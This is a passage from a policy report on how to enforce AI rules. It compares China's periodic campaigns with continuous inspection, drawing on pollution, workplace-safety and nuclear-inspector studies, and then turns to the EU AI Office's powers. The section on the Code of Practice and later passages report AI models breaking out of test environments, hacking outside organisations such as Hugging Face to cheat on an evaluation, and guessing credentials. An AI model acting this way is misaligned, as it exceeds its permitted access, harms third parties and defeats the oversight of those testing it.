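| Zhipu | Built a moderation model for several kinds of media, with extra checks on conversations in which the user's intent reverses |
| MiniMax | Identified and blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software |
| DeepSeek | Put anomaly detection into data collection and preprocessing to catch malicious samples |

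Some of these changes matter for safety beyond content control. Malware is a serious form of misuse, and poisoned training data can give a model hidden faults that later tests miss. But the statement does not describe each company's safeguards before April or include test results from afterwards, so Alibaba's matching may have become much more accurate or only slightly so. The campaign also may not have caused the changes. DeepSeek, for instance, has good reason to keep corrupted data out of its models whatever the CAC does, because bad data makes them worse.

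Huawei's change is the easiest for an outsider to verify, because anyone could submit an app without a filing number and see whether the store accepts it. Unlike the other changes, it has Huawei screen other companies' products, so the CAC gets a check on every new app in the store without using its own staff.

In September the CAC again praised the large companies, reporting that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training material and output and applied the labelling rules more strictly. In the same statement it announced penalties for others. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reproduces seven groups of typical cases. Six concern people who posted on social media, with 23 accounts given as examples. The seventh concerns four websites and platforms whose AI agents produced pornographic or otherwise harmful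 material. The CAC masked part of every name with asterisks, so few readers could identify a violator from the list.

*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps that the CAC sanctioned for labelling violations that year. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's biggest AI developers. The July and September statements do not mention these sanctions, and Mills writes for a minor news site, so the report needs confirmation. If it is right, the CAC was willing to punish a large company over labelling, which is among the easiest duties to check. It would still not show how the CAC treats a large developer whose safety testing is poor.

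The pattern has two plausible explanations. Large developers may comply better. They have legal departments, they want to keep their apps in the stores, and the CAC would quickly notice if Alibaba launched a chatbot without filing it. Or officials may correct large companies in private and punish small ones in public, which a government that wants a strong AI industry might prefer. The statements fit both explanations. Guangdong's office held meetings with major platforms and ordered individual apps to correct their faults, while Zhejiang's offered its major platforms tailored compliance advice. Such advice may work well, but it leaves little public evidence of what the company had been doing wrong.

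These large totals are weak evidence of how campaigns affect frontier developers. The 75,000 accounts penalised in 2026 belonged to users, and the CAC does not report how many of the 14,000 products came from companies that train their own models. Succeeding against thousands of chatbot characters and anonymous video accounts would benefit the Chinese public, but it would not show that a campaign can make DeepSeek or Alibaba test a new model more carefully.

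### What the totals measure

The CAC's totals are enforcement counts, and it is tempting to treat the rise from 3,500 products to 14,000 as a sign of success. Let *N* be the number of AI products on the market, *v* the share that break a rule and *d* the share of violators that officials find and act on. The number of products dealt with is then

*N* × *v* × *d*.

The compliance rate is 1 − *v*. The published total alone does not determine it, because the other two quantities can also change. The invented figures below show four ways the count could quadruple.

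| Case | Products on the market | Share in breach | Share of violators caught | Products dealt with | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 35% | 10% | 3,500 | 65% |
| Second year, larger market | 400,000 | 35% | 10% | 14,000 | 65% |
| Second year, more effort | 100,000 | 35% | 40% | 14,000 | 65% |
| Second year, worse conduct | 200,000 | 70% | 10% | 14,000 | 30% |
| Second year, better conduct | 200,000 | 17.5% | 40% | 14,000 | 82.5% |

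The market certainly grew, with filed services rising from 346 in March 2025 to 868 by the end of April 2026, about two and a half times as many. The CAC also had longer to act, publishing its results 67 days after the launch in 2026 and 51 days after it in 2025. If the market grew as fast as the filings, and officials worked at the same daily rate relative to the size of the market, these two changes alone would have raised the total from 3,500 to about 11,500. This estimate is rough because filed services are probably a poor proxy for the small agents that made up much of the 2025 count, and those agents may have multiplied much faster.

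The rules also covered more in 2026. The labelling measures, not yet in force in June 2025, now applied, and the notice had added open-source communities and data poisoning. An app that met every rule in June 2025 could be in breach a year later without having changed, and the regulator would record an extra violation even though the company had behaved no worse.

Comparing the two phases of 2026 raises the same problem. The number of products fell by more than four-fifths while the number of accounts nearly doubled, probably because the CAC switched its attention from products to accounts, as the notice had said it would. Neither figure alone is good evidence that companies had reformed over the summer or that users had become much worse.

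Content totals can also rise because platforms' filters improve, even if users upload no more illegal material than before. The large platforms remove much of the content automatically, and the September statement describes improvements to their systems, including bigger databases of faces, voices and known violations. If the filters make mistakes, they also remove more lawful posts, and the totals do not separate these from illegal ones.

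Officials could measure compliance with some duties fairly easily by drawing 500 AI apps at random from the main stores in March, July and December and recording how many display a valid number and label their output. The stores already run similar checks. According to the September statement, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo spot-checked and retested apps already on sale, so they must know what share failed. The CAC published no failure rate. If it released one each quarter, outsiders could see whether compliance rose during the campaign and how much of the gain lasted into the winter.

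### Does registration do the work?

Unlike a campaign, the filing requirement is always in force. A company can apply in any month and must complete the filing before it launches. Filing checks a service at entry, so it falls short of continuous inspection. By March 2025, before the first AI campaign began, 346 services had completed it. Their providers had complied without any campaign aimed at AI misuse, though some may have expected one.

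The CAC publishes filing figures every two months, so the 2026 campaign can be compared with the period just after it. The figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's notice of 20 November. The April totals were calculated by subtraction.

| Period in 2026 | New services filed | New apps registered | Total filed | Total registered |
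|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 April | – | – | 868 | 530 |
| May and June, first phase | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July and August, second phase | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September and October, after the campaign | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings averaged about 61 a month during the campaign and 67 a month afterwards. Both figures are higher than the average of 40 a month between March 2025 and April 2026, but that average covers a long period when the pace may already have been climbing. If fear of the campaign had been the main reason to file, the number should have dropped once the campaign ended, unless many companies that applied in the summer had to wait until autumn for approval. The steady rise looks more like the growth of an industry whose members file routinely.

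App registrations, by contrast, nearly doubled from the first phase to the second and rose by another two-thirds in the following two months. The campaign may well have helped, because the CAC reported Huawei's new app store review at the end of the first phase, and a developer without a registration number would then have had trouble listing its app. The timing is weak evidence, though, since the number of apps built on other companies' models was presumably growing fast anyway, and local offices may have cleared a backlog.

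If the store review did cause the rise, both styles of enforcement contributed. The campaign gave Huawei a reason to start checking apps for the registration numbers issued through the filing system. After that, the review could work without a campaign. When a store examines every app on arrival, the chance of detecting a missing number is close to one, so even a modest penalty, such as refusing to list the app, outweighs what most developers would gain by not registering. A summer crackdown cannot keep the chance of detection that high for every unregistered app all year.

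Checks at Huawei's app store miss services that run in a web browser and models that users download from open-source communities. Campaigns can reach these products because officials search for them. The CAC does not publish how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing or registration, so outsiders cannot tell how often the campaign caught products that store checks had missed. The total of 1,245 filed services does not give a compliance rate either, because the number of services that should have filed is unknown.

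Filing also does little to track services after launch. In September and October 2026, 133 new services completed their filings, but the CAC recorded changed information for only one existing service. Many changes to a model may not require a new entry, or some developers may have failed to report changes that do. A regulator would have to examine models already in use to find out which explanation is right.

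## The case for continuous inspection

Officials have to keep inspecting an AI model after launch to learn what it does. Advocates of continuous enforcement want regulators to keep inspecting any business that can cause serious harm. A firm that may see an inspector in any month has reason to buy safety measures that work for years. Inspectors who return to the same firm also learn how it operates, and they can find a fault before it hurts anyone.

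### Steady risk and lasting investment

The invented regulator from the earlier example either runs campaigns, catching 30% of violations in each of four months and 3% in each of the others, or inspects continuously, catching 12% every month. The penalty is still $1 million for each month's violation. Suppose an AI developer has a product that breaks a safety rule. It can sell the product all year and risk the penalties, withdraw it for the four campaign months and lose $150,000 a month, or buy a testing system that makes it compliant. The system costs $5 million and lasts five years, which comes to $1 million a year, ignoring interest.

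| What the developer does | Expected yearly cost under the campaign | Expected yearly cost under steady inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Violates all year | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| Withdraws the product for four months | $0.84 million | $1.56 million |
| Buys the testing system | $1 million | $1 million |

Both regulators make the same total effort, but only steady inspection makes the testing system the cheapest choice. Under the campaign, the developer spends less by complying for only four months, unless the withdrawal this requires costs more than $190,000 a month, in which case it buys the system. For steady inspection to work, the developer must expect it to last. If the developer expects the regulator to give up after three years, the system saves only $4.32 million in penalties, which is less than its price.

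A single case illustrates the argument about knowledge. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied the pollution control board of the Indian state of Gujarat, and its supplement describes the board's dealings with one plant. Inspectors visited in September 2008. In January 2009 the board ordered the plant to close, and 16 days later the plant installed pollution control equipment. Inspectors came back twice within a week and apparently found the equipment inadequate, and in May the board ordered a second closure. The plant then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen after another visit in June. If the board had run a campaign that ended in January, it would have counted the new equipment as a success.

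Early detection matters most where accidents are rare and severe. Politicians sometimes launch an enforcement campaign after a scandal, when a safeguard has already failed. Incident reports, such as those California requires from large AI developers, also arrive after something has gone wrong. Routine inspections give the regulator a chance to notice a weakness before it causes harm.

### Inspections of polluters

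Most research on whether inspections work concerns pollution in the United States. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed studies of federal and state enforcement and found consistent evidence that inspections and penalties reduce later violations, both at the firm that receives them (specific deterrence) and at other firms (general deterrence). Emissions also fell significantly. Some plants that were already within the limits cut their pollution further, according to *Environmental Enforcement*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the paper.

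The table below draws on the figures for individual studies in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), an earlier review for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Only the fourth row has a different source, *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010).

| Plants | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 77 large US pulp and paper mills, 1982–1985 | Organic water pollution in the quarter after an inspection | Up to 20% lower |
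| 47 Canadian pulp and paper mills | Organic water pollution, in response to inspections and the threat of them | About 28% lower |
| 116 US pulp and paper mills, 1979–1990 | Compliance with air pollution rules after an inspection or other enforcement action | About 10% higher |
| US manufacturing plants under the Clean Air Act | Air emissions after an inspection | 15% lower |
| Factories in Zhenjiang, China | Common water pollutants after inspections | 0.4% to 1.2% lower |

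The North American effects are substantial, but several of these studies rely on discharge figures that the plants reported themselves. A manager who fears an inspector may clean up the plant or may just underreport its discharges. Shimshack also warns that different statistical methods can yield different conclusions from the same data.

The effects in Zhenjiang are tiny. *Inspections and emissions in India* (1997) likewise found that formal inspections did not play a major role in reducing emissions, possibly because penalties were low and unlikely.

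Fines seem to be a strong general deterrent. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 US pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all the reduction came from mills other than the one fined. Notices of violation without a fine had little effect. Shimshack describes a separate survey of 233 firms, in which 89% of respondents could recall a penalty against another firm and 63% had taken some environmental action after hearing of one.

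The effect of a fine fell from about 67% in the first year to about 27% in the second. Mills apparently kept revising their opinion of how strict the regulator was, so a regulator that wants to be feared has to keep issuing fines. This is a good argument against long lax periods, but a weaker one against a short campaign every year, which might renew the regulator's reputation just as well. The studies compare more enforcement with less, not steady inspection with the same effort packed into a few months.

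### Workplace inspections by lottery

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces tend to be dangerous, so inspections can look useless when they are compared with uninspected ones. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, which can make inspections look better than they are. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems by randomly choosing some firms in hazardous industries to inspect.

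In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told the US Congress the findings of a *Science* paper of the same title, which he wrote with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make it seem that inspections caused more injuries.

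Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. About 4.4% of the inspected firms did not survive to 2006, against 5.6% of the comparison firms, so inspections do not appear to have driven employers out of business. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a moderate loss of sales is still possible.

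*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the Department of Labor's review of the study, rates the causal evidence as only moderate, though Levine called the design the "gold standard". Cal/OSHA drew the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they chose comparison firms from all those the agency had not inspected, possibly including some it had selected and then skipped. The result is still fairly convincing because the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

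The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that selected workplaces for inspection by lottery. It covered 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that serious injuries fell by only 3% at workplaces the lottery selected and 4% at those inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published version, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

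The gap probably exists mainly because the smaller estimate covers only four years and does not adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that were inspected later anyway. Even on that estimate, an inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries and cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. On the larger estimate, the cost is about $1,400 per injury. Neither figure includes what employers spent on repairs.

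What inspectors do on site also matters. Insurance Journal (2012) reported on a RAND study of a California rule that requires every employer to have an injury prevention programme. Where inspectors looked beyond the written programme and cited a firm for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years. They did so in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they cited only the section that requires a written programme, which carries a fine of $150. Firms that receive the more serious citations may differ from the rest, so the inspections may not have caused the whole decline. Still, an AI regulator that only checks whether a developer has published a safety framework would be like an inspector who only checks for a written programme.

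These lotteries measure what one visit does to the firm that receives it. As Levine acknowledges, his method does not capture how the threat of a visit affects other workplaces, and that threat is central to the case for steady enforcement. The five-year effect also counts against frequent inspection, because it suggests that a regulator could visit each firm every few years and keep most of the benefit. It does not show whether the effect of a visit during a campaign would last as long.

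### Why doubling inspections achieved little in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested inspection frequency directly. Working with the Gujarat board from August 2009, they randomly divided 960 plants into two groups of 480. In the previous year, the average plant had received about 1.2 inspections, and around 40% of plants had received fewer than the rules prescribed. Each plant in the treatment group got one guaranteed extra inspection. It then had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy trials. A lottery assigned the extra visits, so inspectors could not choose where to make them.

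The treatment roughly doubled inspections but raised compliance only slightly. Near the end of the trial, some plants also received a letter reminding them of the limits. Among plants that received no letter, 59.5% of pollution readings were within the limits with ordinary inspections, compared with about 62% with extra inspections. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The letters had no significant effect either.

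Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor targeting. When the board's inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those suspected of the worst pollution might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the trial, the researchers estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

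They also found that the board's information about pollution was poor. The two findings are compatible because an inspector does not need to guess very well to do better than random selection. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are heavy polluters and would each cut 100 tonnes after an inspection, while the other 90 would each cut 5 tonnes. Ten random inspections would reach one heavy polluter on average and cut pollution by 145 tonnes. If an inspector chose ten plants and only four were heavy polluters, the inspections would cut 430 tonnes, about three times as much.

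Weak punishment probably contributed too. In the year before the trial, the board issued roughly one closure order for every 16 inspections. Estimates in the supplement imply that even after a reading more than five times the limit, officials took no action against the plant about 70% of the time. The officials who decided on sanctions did not know which reports came from the extra inspections, so they treated those reports like any others. Doubling the visits therefore produced more reports, but these usually led to no further action.

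Random visits may have worked better in California than in Gujarat partly because the comparison firms in California had gone at least two years without an inspection, whereas the average plant in Gujarat already saw an inspector about once a year. Managers may well learn more from a first visit than from a third.

The trial is a strong argument against spreading inspections evenly across firms, but not against spreading them evenly over time. A regulator can keep its total effort steady from month to month, give every firm some chance of a visit and send the remaining inspectors where it expects the worst problems. It can identify those places with statistics instead of relying on inspectors' hunches. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the US workplace agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using statistical predictions to choose sites. Sending inspectors to the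 workplaces with the highest expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Publishing such a formula also gives inspectors less room for favouritism, though firms could try to manipulate the data behind it.

### Capture and the auditors of Gujarat

The main worry about continuous inspection is favouritism. Its advocates recommend regular contact, but an inspector who deals with the same managers for years may come to share their view of the risks, rely on them for information or hope to work for them. Campaigns interrupt such relationships by bringing in outsiders.

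An inspector's familiarity with a firm raises the chance that violations are punished, while capture lowers it. Suppose a stranger finds 30% of a firm's violations and reports all of them, while an inspector who knows the firm well finds 60% but reports only a quarter of those. Each violation then has a 30% chance of being punished under the stranger and a 15% chance under the familiar inspector, so the regulator is better off sending the stranger.

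A second trial in Gujarat shows that a regulator can change what people report by changing whom they depend on. State rules required certain plants to hire private firms for yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could drop it after a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) found this system "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

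The trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants in two industrial clusters, according to GlobalDev, a development research blog. The International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes the new scheme, which the researchers applied to about half of the plants. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each plant every year, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received their fees from a central pool, so plants could not withhold payment after an unwelcome result. Officials also repeated a random selection of the audits, known as back-checks, to see whether the reports were true.

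The same reasoning applies to auditors as to polluters. Let *g* be what an auditor gains from a false report, *c* the chance that somebody exposes it and *l* what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays when

*c* × *l* > *g*.

Under the old system, *g* included next year's contract, and *c* was probably close to zero because there were no back-checks. Random assignment and central payment removed most of *g*, and back-checks raised *c*.

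Auditors under the new scheme filed reports that were statistically indistinguishable from the truth. The plants responded by improving their performance over time, according to Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers.

All 473 plants were also among the 960 in the inspection trial, and the researchers assigned the two treatments independently, which makes the difference in results striking. Doubling the visits barely affected compliance, while giving auditors a reason to tell the truth led plants to pollute less. This regulator seems to have lacked honest information more than it lacked inspections.

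The reform only partly answers the objection about capture. The auditors were private contractors, and salaried inspectors face different temptations. Changing auditors every year also loses much of the knowledge they would gain by returning to the same company. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the result does not show how much each one contributed. The scheme also needs an honest office to assign the auditors. In Guiyang, where the city itself had agreed to shield a company, random assignment by the local environmental bureau would have achieved little. For AI, the lesson applies most directly to outside evaluators, because a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator puts that evaluator in the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

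### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, keeps them at the same site for years, and tries to control the relationships they form there. This is about the fullest form of continuous inspection in use. The inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed earlier faults. They also hear employees' safety concerns and sometimes come at night or at weekends. When something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment.

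Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a review from the programme's early years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the resident programme to a pilot that began in 1974. The commission adopted the programme in 1977 and sent out 20 residents the following year. It expanded the programme quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and by 1981 it had residents at every operating site.

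The NRC has several safeguards against capture. An inspector may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which is enough time to learn a complicated plant but also to make friends there. Inspectors must disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. The agency also discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, which can be hard because they usually live in the same community. Inspectors from regional offices and headquarters also visit, giving the agency a second opinion somewhat like Gujarat's back-checks.

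Resident inspection takes a lot of staff. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) counted 55 operating plants in January 2026, so two inspectors at each plant means at least 110 people. The NRC put the total at about 150 in 2022, including inspectors at fuel factories and construction sites. Each needs lengthy training and has to pass an examination board. Assuming an inspector costs $250,000 a year, the pair at one plant costs as much as about 147 of the federal workplace inspections described above. No regulator could afford that for every factory or app developer, but one might for the handful of frontier developers. Two residents at each of six companies would be 12 posts, though the regulator would have to find people who understand the models and are willing to work for a government salary.

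Evidence that resident inspectors prevent accidents is harder to find than evidence on ordinary inspections, because the commission placed residents at every site and left no plants without them to compare. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for a change in their frequency to tell us much. The case for residents therefore depends mostly on what they can observe, not on a measured reduction in harm.

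The programme also faces pressure from the nuclear industry, which has lobbied for fewer inspections to reduce its costs, as Utility Dive reported when the agency was considering an earlier round of cuts. On 25 March 2026 the commission voted to scale back inspections. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that this decision, together with changes from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, reduces baseline inspection hours by 38%. Two resident inspectors remain at each plant, but regional inspections become smaller and less frequent, and inspectors will do some of their work remotely.

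The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to better performance across the industry and to areas where many hours of inspection produced very few findings. The cuts may be a sensible use of staff, but there may be few findings because plants follow the rules when they expect an inspection. The new system will also document fewer findings of very low safety significance, so later totals will be hard to compare with earlier ones. With fewer regional visits, the agency will also have fewer outsiders to notice when a resident inspector has become too close to the plant.

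## Who supervises AI developers in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Union nor the United States stations inspectors at AI companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. The EU comes closest to continuous supervision. Its AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models all year round, and the law lets the European Commission demand documents, test models and fine developers. California relies on developers' reports to the state and on its attorney general, who can sue them. New York has passed a similar law, which had not yet taken effect in December 2026. The main federal sweep concerned deceptive marketing rather than dangerous models.

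### A year of duties without penalties

The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Every provider had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models also took on the testing, security and incident-reporting duties described earlier. The Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, says the AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues", in which it worked with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls the approach in that period very cooperative.

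A developer that ignored its duties in that year faced no fine, so the *f* in the deterrence inequality was mainly possible damage to its reputation. It still had some reason to prepare, because a testing system bought in 2025 would also be useful once penalties began.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm WSGR. A company could delay its duties by continuing to sell an old model, but frontier developers would gain little because they compete by releasing new ones.

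### The powers that began in August 2026

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information (Article 91), conduct evaluations (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | When it needs the information to assess compliance | A deadline for handing over documents, and liability for errors even if its lawyers wrote the answer |
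| Evaluate a model | When the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Demands for access to the model, including its source code |
| Request measures | When necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, after an evaluation has raised serious concern | Orders to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to provide information or access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

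The maximum fine is the same for hiding a breach as for committing one, which gives providers less reason to withhold evidence. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion might hold test records that would prove a serious breach. If the Commission could fine it at most €100 million for withholding the records but up to €300 million for the breach, the provider might do better to withhold them. Setting both maximums at €300 million removes much of that incentive, although the actual fines could still differ.

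The Commission's procedure for fining a provider is slow compared with a Chinese campaign. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps delay the penalty for a guilty company, but they also lower the chance of penalising a compliant one, which strengthens the incentive to comply, as the Chinese factory closures showed.

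None of these articles sets a minimum number of evaluations or gives officials the right to enter a developer's offices. The Commission could use the same powers to test every frontier model twice a year or to question a few companies after each scandal. It has called the compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues may well be continuous, but outsiders cannot see how often they happen or what developers change as a result.

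### What signing the Code of Practice buys

The AI Act lets providers use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. The Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

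This arrangement saves staff time, and signatories have made specific promises that officials can check. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. But if officials inspect signatories less, a company can lower its chance of being caught by signing, whether or not it keeps its promises.

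In 2026, three developers that had signed the Code disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI said in July that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies, partly by guessing credentials. These accidents do not prove that the Code is useless, since nobody knows how many it prevented, but they show that a signature is a poor reason to inspect a frontier developer less.

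### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its new powers took effect. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent outside testing and monitor models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission separately contacted providers that had not published summaries of their training data.

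Christoph argued in May that early requests to all signatories would establish a routine baseline, whereas waiting for a failure would show that the AI Office meant to react to events. The August questionnaires look more like the first approach, but they will amount to continuous enforcement only if the office asks again next year and checks the answers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, said that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

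On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

By October the AI Office was pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation into the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month, though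 Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the decision might slip to January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore not yet opened a formal case against either company. That is not unusually slow compared with its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, and X received its first fine in December 2025. Christoph nevertheless believes that the platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the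 Commission asking questions. If that is right, the requests to AI companies may already have had some effect, but there is no measure of compliance before and after August to confirm it.

The summer's incidents are also a poor test of deterrence, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them in July, when the duties to assess and reduce risks already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. They show more about how the AI Office learns of incidents. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to Yicai. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an accident in May, in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

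A supervisor that depends on companies to report their own accidents will often miss the companies that behave worst. The AI Office has tried to find other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers, a complaint form, and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. All three are always open, so they raise the chance of detection throughout the year. Whistleblowers can also report internal failures that no customer would notice.

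### Models that have not been released

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act on accidents that happen during testing. The Commission told Soares that the obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the AI Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. He thought using the Office's powers on an unreleased model "raises complex interpretive questions".

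If the Commission has to wait until a model is released, supervision starts after some of the most dangerous work is over. A developer first learns what a new model can do during internal tests, and the models that attacked outside companies in 2026 did so from test environments. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model also achieves little if the model was never on sale.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a related difficulty with Soares. A provider can say that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they can demand to prevent the next incident, for example that a developer restrict a model's internet access until the safety problem is solved. Such a demand would apply to how the developer runs its tests, so it would still be useful after the developer replaced the model.

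### Thirty-six people

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, barely one for each company that received a questionnaire in August. The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks and carry out evaluations. Christoph cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and warns that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

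Whether 36 people are enough depends on how the office uses them. If there are six frontier developers, the unit could assign six people to each, three times as many as the NRC keeps at a nuclear plant, but only if it did nothing else. It also has to read dozens of questionnaires, prepare legal cases and deal with smaller providers. A few large investigations could easily take up most of its staff, leaving the other developers with little supervision until the cases end. The EU would then have periods of lax enforcement, as it would under a campaign, even though nobody had chosen that approach.

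National authorities enforce the rules on many chatbots and deepfakes, while the AI Office handles both systems from companies that also make the underlying model and systems built into the largest online platforms. Member states had until August 2025 to set up a single contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai.

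### California and New York

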